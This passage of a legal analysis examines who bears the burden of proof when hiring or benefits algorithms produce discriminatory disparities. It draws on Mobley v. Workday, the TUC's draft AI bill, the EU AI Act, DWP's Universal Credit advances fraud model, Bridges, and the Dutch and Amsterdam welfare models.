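Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software company Workday, and he says all of them rejected him. One job allegedly matched the work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard as a contractor. Another company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55am. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part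 and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). In deciding the motion, Judge Rita Lin had to assume his allegations were true.

Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that this covers an outside company to which employers have delegated a traditional function, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program rejects them. An earlier court had held a pension administrator liable as an agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. Lin observed that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

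She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers using it knowing. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew. Lin concluded that nobody seemed to be liable without agency liability. In Britain, *Reynolds* may also mean that nobody is liable in such a case.

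The agency theory does not cover every supplier. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. The claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination failed because Mobley had not identified a customer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of any such discrimination. A British claimant relying on section 112 would face a similar difficulty.

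In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Either the employer must have received that result or the system must have rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

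Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone and that employers can turn off or ignore its AI features. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in that period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the size of the group was no reason to withhold notice. For this preliminary stage, she treated the AI system as a single policy that affected everyone in the group. She did not decide how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms, which is the central question in dividing responsibility between them. Workday can still ask her to break up the group after the evidence has been gathered.

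The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* describes a later order that added tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and required Workday to propose a timetable for identifying the customers that had turned on the AI features. Workday supplied a customer list in October 2025. More than three months later, the applicants' lawyers had not subpoenaed any outside company. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin questioned whether the lawyers could represent so many people.

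On 6 March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). If the appeals court for California agreed with them, the nationwide age claim would fail regardless of the evidence about the software. Workday sought permission to appeal the point immediately, but the district court refused (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

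On 22 June Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customer is not liable. That goes well beyond section 110. Workday has since filed an answer denying all liability, and none of these rulings decides whether its tools discriminate.

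### Evidence that the applicants could not get

The applicants asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order of 29 May 2026.

Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was to give legal advice, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday as saying publicly that it tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the litigation was not enough to give up the privilege. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a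 newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that Workday would put the privilege at risk if it used favourable results to defend itself in court.

The customers' data raised a different problem, because American litigants have to hand over only what they possess or control. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The contract lets Workday disclose that data if a court orders it to. In 2025 Lin had counted this exception as a reason to think Workday could identify the applicants who should receive notice. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday control, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. By then, some subpoenaed customers had replied that the applicants should ask Workday.

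Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could show what it knew about possible disparities. In June, Lin upheld the ruling on the tests, calling it "well-reasoned".

The privilege matters so much because the applicants have to prove that a disparity exists. If Workday had to justify its model, it could still keep its tests secret, but it would need other evidence to avoid losing. British law also protects legal advice, and a tribunal would not normally hold a claim of privilege against the party making it, but a party with the burden of proof would still need evidence to meet it.

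Shifting the burden would also change how companies test their models. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to have lawyers design confidential tests from the start and to keep these separate from tests for regulators. A company that did so could publish one set of results and keep another private. If it expected to have to justify its model, it would have more reason to commission tests it was willing to disclose.

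The party that bears the burden may still need evidence held by the other, because the deployer has the applicants' records and the developer has its own tests. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their scoring data and to any bias test results before signing a contract. A large employer may manage that, but a small one probably needs the law to give it those rights.

### The TUC's draft bill

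The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, has proposed putting the burden on employers. Its draft was written by two barristers, Allen and Masters (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, and has not become law. Clause 29 would add three subsections to section 136 of the Equality Act, the general rule on the burden of proof:

- **Burden (3A).** This applies if someone is alleged to have breached Part 5 of the Act, which covers work, "as a result of reliance on an artificial intelligence system". Unless that person shows that neither they nor the system breached it, "the court must hold that the contravention occurred".
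- **Defence (3B).** An employer or its agent that cannot show this still has a defence if it did not create or modify the system, audited it for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions, and had safeguards in place to remove the risk of discrimination after the audit. The safeguards must include monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.
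- **Other companies (3C).** If the defence succeeds, others in the value chain can still be liable under the Equality Act "beyond Part 5 (work)".

The value chain runs from acquiring training data to configuring the finished application. A tribunal judging an audit would have to consider official guidance, technical standards and any certification by an approved body. An employer could not use the defence if it deployed the system for a purpose it had not envisaged when acquiring the system. Under other clauses, the system's decisions would count as the employer's own, and employees who relied on those decisions would be protected from personal liability.

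| Stage | Section 69 | The TUC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the claim | The claimant proves equal work with a better-paid comparator | The claimant alleges a breach resulting from reliance on an AI system |
| Cause and direct discrimination | The employer must prove the factor and show that it is not direct discrimination | The employer must show that neither it nor the system discriminated |
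| Group disadvantage | The claimant must prove it | The employer must disprove it or justify the practice |
| Justification | The employer must prove it | The employer must prove it |
| If the employer cannot explain the result | The claimant wins | The claimant wins unless the audit defence applies |

The draft is much more generous to claimants than section 69 at the start of a case, because they need only make an allegation, without a comparator, selection rates or a paired test. It is less generous at the end, because an employer can win without explaining the decision.

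In one example in the explanatory notes, an employer buys a system that recommends salaries, and the employer audits it and monitors its results. A trained manager checks a recommendation, finds nothing unreasonable in it, and pays a woman less than a man. The employer cannot say exactly why the system suggested those figures, but its monitoring has found no general pattern of lower pay for women. According to the notes, the employer would have a defence. If the two were doing equal work, the employer would lose today under section 69, because it could not prove what caused the difference. Section 136 also applies to equal pay claims, so the draft would apparently weaken the existing pay rules for employers that buy their software.

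The woman might then have nobody else to sue. Subsection (3C) preserves other companies' liability but does not create any, and under the rest of the Act a developer will seldom be liable to an employee or applicant it has no dealings with. She would have a better chance if the developer counted as her employer's agent. The developer could not use the audit defence, because it created the system.

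The defence also depends heavily on the quality of the audit. An employer would need the developer's help to audit the training data, and many of New York's published audits had too little data to rule out a disparity.

### Duties in the EU and Colorado

The European Union and Colorado have divided duties between developers and deployers, so that some of the evidence should exist before anyone brings a claim. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

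Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the law's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care. This presumption is a milder form of the TUC's audit defence. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and focuses on giving people information and a way to challenge decisions.

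| | EU AI Act | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manage risks, examine the training data for bias, document and test the system, and give deployers instructions | Give deployers information about the system's intended uses, data and limitations |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data it controls, keep logs and inform the people affected | Tell people about the system and, after an adverse decision, explain its role and offer correction of wrong data and human review |

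The AI Act divides duties between developer and deployer in line with what each is likely to know. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the developer's duties.

Neither law sets out who has to prove what in a discrimination claim. That depends on the equality laws of each EU country and on American civil rights law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the companies' fault had caused the harm. A rejected applicant may therefore benefit from documents that the AI Act required a developer to write, but the Act does not make the developer lose the case for failing to write them.

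### Placing the burden

Putting the whole burden on the deployer would be the simplest rule. An applicant knows which company rejected her but may not know whose software it used. The deployer chose the system, decided how to use it and benefits from faster screening. Section 69 already puts the burden on the employer, so the retailer Next had to justify its pay rates even though it had taken them from a market it did not control. The rule should also push developers to cooperate, because employers would be reluctant to buy a model they might have to explain without the developer's help. But a small employer may have no real choice of supplier, and could lose a case because it had no way to get the evidence it needed.

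The case for putting the burden on the developer is that it can correct a fault once for all its customers and may be the only company able to detect it. Suppose 20 employers use the same model, and each has 50 male and 50 female applicants and selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The gap at each employer is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Across all 2,000 applicants, it is 5.2 standard errors, as in the running example. The developer would have to compare men and women within each employer before combining the results, because raw totals can mislead if women apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone. It would also need its customers' permission to use the data.

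However, a developer cannot justify a model without reference to a particular job, because the aim that needs justifying is the employer's, such as finding a competent nurse, rather than the developer's aim of selling software. The developer also cannot account for a threshold it did not choose. The developer of a general-purpose language model may not even know that a customer is using it to select staff. In that case, it would make more sense to treat the company that wrote the hiring instructions as the developer, whether that is the employer or an intermediary.

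A shared burden fits the evidence best, but it could let each company blame the other, as Workday's customers did when they sent the applicants back to Workday for data. A workable version would let the applicant make her whole claim against the deployer, which could then bring in the developer. The deployer would have to prove its aim and justify its threshold, while the developer would have to prove what the model predicts, which features produced the gap and why a fairer version would not have worked. If either failed, the applicant would win and could recover full compensation from either company.

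The applicant's compensation should not depend on dividing the disparity between the employer and the developer. In the example at the start of this section, interviewing only people who scored 70 or more widened the gap between men and women from three points to ten. The employer is not solely responsible for the extra seven points, because the higher threshold widened the gap only because the developer's model gave more of the top scores to men. The two companies can argue about their shares after the applicant has been paid. A careful audit could then reduce the employer's share without defeating her claim, provided the law stopped developers from using their contracts to pass the cost of their own failures to their customers.

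## Benefits decisions made by public bodies

A government department that builds its own model and uses it to check benefit claims is both developer and deployer, so it cannot blame a supplier for the result. But a claimant whose benefit it delays or refuses has no contract with the department for an equality clause to change, and no colleague doing equal work. The closest equivalent to a comparator is someone who was equally entitled to the benefit and received it without a check.

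### Routes to court

Section 29 of the Equality Act covers services and public functions, including paying benefits and checking claims for fraud. The general rules on indirect discrimination and the burden of proof apply. The Act largely exempts anything that other legislation requires a public body to do, so a claimant cannot use section 29 to challenge the lower rate of Universal Credit for single people under 25. A fraud model is open to challenge because no legislation requires the Department for Work and Pensions to have one.

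The public sector equality duty in section 149 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. An earlier version, limited to race, followed the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry into the police's handling of a Black teenager's murder. Until then, the law had made organisations liable only if someone could show they had discriminated. The new duty required public bodies to examine their own practices without waiting for a complaint, according to a passage quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). People enforce the duty through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully.

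The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. Benefits usually fall within one of those rights, the right to property. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains that Article 14 covers indirect as well as direct discrimination. The article's list of protected grounds ends with "other status", so it can cover some characteristics that the Equality Act leaves out.

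| Route | What the claimant must prove | What the public body must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 29, direct discrimination | Facts that suggest a protected characteristic was the reason | That it was not | Compensation |
| Section 29, indirect discrimination | A practice puts her and her group at a particular disadvantage | The practice is proportionate | Compensation or a declaration |
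| Section 149 | The body did not properly consider equality | Formally nothing, but it needs records showing that it did | A declaration, or an order quashing the decision |
| Article 14 | Different treatment, or a disproportionate effect on her group | An objective and reasonable justification | A declaration, and sometimes compensation |

Courts may also give a government more leeway than they give an employer. In *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the UK Supreme Court upheld a rule that limited child payments to two children, although it affected more women than men. The court said that judges should generally respect the choices of government and Parliament on social and economic policy, but should examine more closely any differences based on grounds such as sex or race. Parliament debated and passed the two-child rule, but it did not vote on the features or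 threshold of any fraud model, so courts have less reason to defer to the officials who chose them.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

The leading case on the equality duty and software concerns policing. South Wales Police used AFR Locate to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. According to *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a set of slides by a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty (Goulding, 2021), the force deployed the system about 70 times and scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, twice, including once at a protest.

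Bridges argued that the force had never properly considered whether the software misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often. The lower court rejected this argument because there was "no specific reason" to assume that the software's accuracy varied with sex or ethnicity. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020, holding that the force could not rely on a lack of evidence of bias because the purpose of the duty was to make it look for such evidence.

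The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the police. The duty is "non-delegable", meaning a public body remains responsible for it whatever its supplier does. The force should have tested the software itself or found someone independent to verify it.

The police also said that one of their officers had studied the people the system matched and had seen no sign of bias. But the system deleted the images of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew how many men and women it had scanned. If it had wrongly matched 20 men and 10 women, for example, men might seem worse off, but if it had scanned 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the error rate would be 0.5% for men and 1% for women. The police also pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted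 on it. The court accepted that this was a useful safeguard but not that it satisfied the duty, since people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

The court decided the case without needing to find that the software was biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat the case as being about who should have to test a government algorithm and prove whether it discriminates. *Bridges* makes the public body responsible for testing before anyone has shown a disparity, which is earlier than section 69 requires an employer to explain one.

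Section 149 regulates how a public body reaches a decision, not what it decides. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, summarises the court's view that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies accountable. Even so, a department that tests its model, finds a large disparity and considers it conscientiously can comply with section 149 and keep using the model. Anyone who wants the department to justify the disparity has to use one of the other legal routes.

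### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine learning model to look for fraud in advance requests in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The model was trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It refers the riskiest to an official, who decides whether to pay. The official also receives some requests chosen at random, and is not told which those are or what score any request received.

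At first, DWP published almost nothing about the model's effect on different groups, saying only that its results did not "present any immediate concerns" (Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*). Public Law Project then used freedom of information law to obtain an analysis from February 2024, which had found statistically significant disparities for all the characteristics tested, including age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department agreed to publish its analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

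The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred people and how often an official then refused the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the advance. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
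|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

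All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The figure of 49.24 should be read with caution because people aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP regards a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. The model passed this test for couples, people with an illness and people under 35, and failed it for non-UK nationals and people aged 45 or over. The test is too easy to pass. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, although referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, and DWP still counts this as a good result because both figures are below 1.

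A more useful measure would be how often the model refers people who turn out to have made a legitimate request. If p is the share of correct referrals in the comparison group, R is a group's relative likelihood of referral and T is the relative likelihood that its referrals were correct, the relative rate of mistaken referrals is

R × (1 − p × T) ÷ (1 − p)

DWP has not published p, but its other figures suggest a rough upper limit. It advanced £0.8 billion in 2024–25 and estimates that between zero and £60 million of this (up to 7.5%) was lost to fraud and error. It also found fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in a random control sample. If the sample was representative and fraudulent requests were of average size, at most about 22% of referrals were correct, and most of the people referred had made legitimate requests.

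If p is 20%, mistaken referrals were about 3.1 times as common among people aged 55 to 65 as among those aged 35 to 44, and 2.3 times as common among non-UK nationals as among UK nationals. Couples were mistakenly referred about as often as single people (a ratio of 0.99). The ratio for non-UK nationals hardly depends on the guess about p, and it cannot fall below 2.27 as long as their referrals were no more likely to be correct than those of UK nationals.

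DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. Its reasons were that a human made the decision, the model was effective and the delay was short. Half of the legitimate requests that the model referred were paid within a day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged were typically paid the same day. The department also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

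### Nationality and the missing groups

The assessment wrongly describes nationality as a characteristic that the Equality Act mentions but does not protect. Under section 9 of the Act, race includes nationality, so a difference between UK and non-UK nationals is a difference by race. The analysis from February 2024 had treated nationality as protected. The mistake matters under section 149 because a department can hardly have due regard to race discrimination if it does not recognise the evidence of it.

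The department did not analyse sex, ethnicity or disability as the Act defines them, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions to meet the department's 70% minimum response rate. Caution about unrepresentative answers is sensible, but under *Bridges* a public body that lacks the relevant material has a duty to acquire it. DWP could at least ask a random sample of the people it refers. It has still done much more than South Wales Police had, so a challenge under section 149 would probably focus on these gaps rather than on a complete failure to consider equality.

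### The model under the material factor defence

If the stages of section 69 applied, the comparison would be between two people who both made legitimate requests, instead of two people doing equal work. According to the figures, people in some groups were much more likely to be stopped.

The claimant would probably establish a particular disadvantage, because the disadvantage does not have to be serious. DWP would say that a day's delay is trivial, but a short delay can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food, and a median does not show how long the slowest payments took. The figures also leave out anyone whose legitimate request an official wrongly refused, because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral.

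DWP explains the difference in referrals by saying that they follow the risk of fraud. After *BMC*, it would have to say what the model measures and how that produced the difference. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, does not explain either. It says the model uses "claim characteristics", but withholds its architecture, its training data and how often DWP uses it. Rights to an explanation of automated decisions may not help either, since DWP says officials make every decision.

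On the published evidence alone, DWP's explanation would fail. There are good reasons not to publish details that would help fraudsters, but a defendant that bears the burden of proof has to put its evidence before the court, if necessary with restrictions on who can see it. DWP built the model itself and could presumably rerun it to identify the features responsible for the disparity.

The explanation looks particularly weak for people aged 55 to 65, because the model referred them more often and its referrals of them were correct less often. It is more plausible for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were about as accurate as everyone else's, but equal accuracy does not prove that they committed fraud more often. If 5% of requests from each of two groups were fraudulent and officials chose which to check at random within each group, the checks would be equally accurate even if officials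 checked one group twice as often. The random control sample could help show whether fraud rates differed if DWP published the results by nationality.

**Taint.** The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK under the Brexit agreements, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality and closed the case in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) says that the regulator was assured, on the basis of classified information, that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. This is useful evidence against direct discrimination, but it does not answer a claim of indirect discrimination. Hypothetically, a feature such as a recently issued National Insurance number could disadvantage non-UK nationals without mentioning nationality.

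The IMA also concluded that the EU citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2.27 unless the disparity falls entirely on other non-UK nationals. DWP's figures do not separate the two groups.

The target could also be tainted, because the model learned from officials' past decisions and DWP judges its accuracy by their current ones. If officials refuse foreign applicants too readily, the model will learn to refer more of them, and the officials' refusals will make those referrals look correct. Hiding the scores stops officials from following the model but does not correct their assumptions.

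**Justification.** Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, and it goes beyond saving money because it stops public funds going to people who are not entitled to them. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit at £6.7 billion in 2025–26, but the advances model can address only a small part of that sum. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the department's most senior official, Schofield, said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then rejected (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025).

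DWP's fairness assessment says the model contributed to more than halving fraud on advances. The letter suggests that this contribution was small. Fraud had cost an estimated £100 million to £150 million over 18 months before the National Audit Office reported on it in 2020, when the model did not yet exist. The department's later estimates are £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These two ranges overlap, and DWP does not check a random sample of advances to measure fraud. Most of any improvement presumably came from DWP's other controls. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* asks what the model costs, a figure needed to work out whether it saves money overall.

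The model would still pass the rational connection test, because it finds fraud nearly three times as often as random checks. DWP would find it harder to show that the disparity was reasonably necessary. In the transparency record, DWP answered a question about the alternatives it had considered by saying that its other fraud controls complement the model. It did not say whether a different set of features, a higher threshold or more random checks would catch a similar amount of fraud with less effect on older people and non-UK nationals. The tribunal's decision in *Allonby* was overturned because of a similar omission.

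DWP's plan to retrain the model also suggests it thinks a fairer version is possible. A court might let DWP use the existing model in the meantime, as the Prison Service was allowed to keep its old pay scale for a while in *Naeem*. The case for allowing this would weaken the longer DWP went without a better model.

### What DWP has disclosed since

The fairness assessment is still the most detailed account of the model's effects. In September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about the model's effectiveness. The following month an MP asked how many claims DWP's models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none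 of these figures and stated that DWP does not use artificial intelligence "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to an official for review, but it does not show whom the model selects.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department again says staff will make all decisions. If it adopts the model, the same questions will arise on a larger scale, because a review can affect someone's whole benefit, not only an advance. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's own analyses had already found disparities in several other pilot models, and that the department went to court to keep details of the advances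 model's data risks secret.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A public body can do great harm before it has to explain its decisions, as happened in the Netherlands. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded back everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. Many families fell into serious debt.

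A risk model helped choose which claims officials would examine, and for a time one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who examined high-risk claims were not told why the model had selected those claims. The officials therefore could not have given parents the reason, even if the law had required it.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often, and said this created a presumption of discrimination that the tax authority would have to rebut in individual cases. This shifted the burden of proof, but only years after most of the damage was done. The model's selection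 figures could have triggered the same presumption while the model was still in use.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid a repeat when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which social assistance applications needed investigation. The city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* access to the project, and they published their findings in June 2025.

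The designers chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. In the first tests it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The designers then reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more and others for less. In the standard version of this method, the weight of each case is

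w = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Suppose the data covers 400 foreign and 600 Dutch applicants, and investigators found problems with 240 applicants in each group. The problem rate is 60% for foreign applicants, 40% for Dutch applicants and 48% overall. A foreign applicant with a problem gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.48 ÷ 0.24 = 0.8, and one without a problem gets 0.40 × 0.52 ÷ 0.16 = 1.3. For Dutch applicants, the weights are 1.2 and about 0.87. The weighted problem rate is then 48% in both groups, so the model no longer learns that features common among foreign applicants indicate a problem merely because that group had a higher rate of recorded problems.

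After the correction, tests on past data showed little remaining difference by nationality. But in a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than human caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. Amsterdam abandoned it that November.

Amsterdam would have had little chance of justifying its model under the proportionality test, because its caseworkers already achieved the same aim with fewer investigations. The city learned this by comparing the model with the caseworkers on live cases. Under *Bridges*, the equality duty continues after a system goes into use, and Amsterdam's pilot shows why a British department should not rely on a correction that has worked only on old data. DWP's retrained model will also need a test on live cases, with results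 for each group and a comparison with random checks.

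## Arguments against shifting the burden, and the record of equal pay claims

Amsterdam paid for its own tests of Smart Check and abandoned the system when it failed them. A duty to justify disparities would push many employers and lenders to do similar testing, and opponents think the duty would do more harm than good. The best-known statement of their case is *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. It targets disparate-impact liability, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

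### Disparities between groups that differ

The order objects to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The argument is that groups can differ in experience, qualifications or debts, and a fair model will then select them at different rates. On this view, a disparity does not show whether a model is fair, so a company should not have to defend itself merely because its model produces one.

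Suppose 100 companies use hiring models and 20 of the models are biased. A large and statistically significant gap between groups appears in 16 of the biased models, but also in 32 of the fair ones. If that gap were enough to shift the burden, 48 companies would have to explain it, and two thirds of them would have a fair model. Equal pay claims start from better evidence, because a finding of equal work rules out many innocent explanations for a difference in pay. If comparing only similarly qualified applicants cut the false alarms from 32 to 8 and still flagged the 16 biased models, two thirds of the 24 flagged companies would have a biased model.

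A disparity alone is weak evidence, as the objection holds, but the burden of proof is only a duty to answer, and whether to impose it also depends on who can answer and how easily. Suppose that all 16 companies with biased models lose, and that a tenth of the 32 with fair models (about three) lose because they cannot explain their gaps. If applicants had to prove bias without access to the models, they might win against only two of the 16. Shifting the burden would then catch 14 more biased models but wrongly find against three companies with fair ones. If half of the fair companies could not explain their gaps, there would be 16 wrong results, and the case for shifting the burden would be poor. The dispute is therefore largely about how hard it is to explain a fair model.

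In practice, employers can rebut the presumption. HMRC, the Co-operative Group and the Prison Service all won their cases, and Next won on basic pay even though the claimants had proved group disadvantage. American employers can also win by proving business necessity, unless the claimant then identifies a workable alternative.

### Pressure towards quotas

An employer can be sure of avoiding these claims only if every group does equally well, and defending a claim is expensive even if the employer wins. Opponents conclude that cautious employers will equalise their results by taking race or sex into account, which is itself discrimination. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) argues that the law then "seems to both forbid and require the same conduct".

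This argument is weak in Britain because it assumes that equal results are legally safe. If the company in the running example gave 50 of the men's interviews to women because of their sex, it would face a claim from the men that it could not justify, in place of a claim from the women that it might have justified. Choosing a neutral model with a smaller gap is much safer. Some pressure to equalise results would remain, though, because an employer might adjust them quietly, and rejected men would find that as hard to prove as rejected women now find bias.

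The pressure also depends on which gaps trigger the duty. Two groups almost never have exactly the same selection rate, so a rule that covered every gap would worry far more companies than one limited to large, statistically significant gaps among similarly qualified people.

A company might also drop a useful model and go back to managers' judgement, which nobody can rerun. The TUC's draft bill would encourage this because it shifts the burden only for decisions that rely on AI. Section 69 applies however an employer sets pay, and a rule that broad would remove the advantage of returning to human judgement. Companies can still avoid a broad rule, however. Downie (2019) points out in *Preferential pay protection* that an employer can deprive women of a comparator by contracting out the men's jobs.

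### The incentive not to test

A company that tests its model for disparities may create evidence against itself. If finding a disparity leaves it worse off than not testing, a sensible company will not test. After the rulings in *Mobley v. Workday*, lawyers advised keeping bias tests confidential, which suggests that companies take the risk seriously.

However, the incentive depends on who bears the burden. Suppose a claim is worth £1 million, a test costs £50,000, and the company's chances of losing are as follows.

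| | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove her case | 10% chance of losing: £100,000 | 30% chance of losing, plus the test: £350,000 |
| The company must justify its model | 80% chance of losing: £800,000 | 30% chance of losing, plus the test: £350,000 |

When the claimant bears the burden of proof, testing its model costs the company an extra £250,000, because she may obtain the results. Shifting the burden to the company means that testing saves it £450,000, because without test results it would have little evidence to give a tribunal.

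This reply works only once the burden has shifted. A company could prevent that shift by never recording applicants' sex, so the law would also have to count missing records against the company, much as the EU Pay Transparency Directive does.

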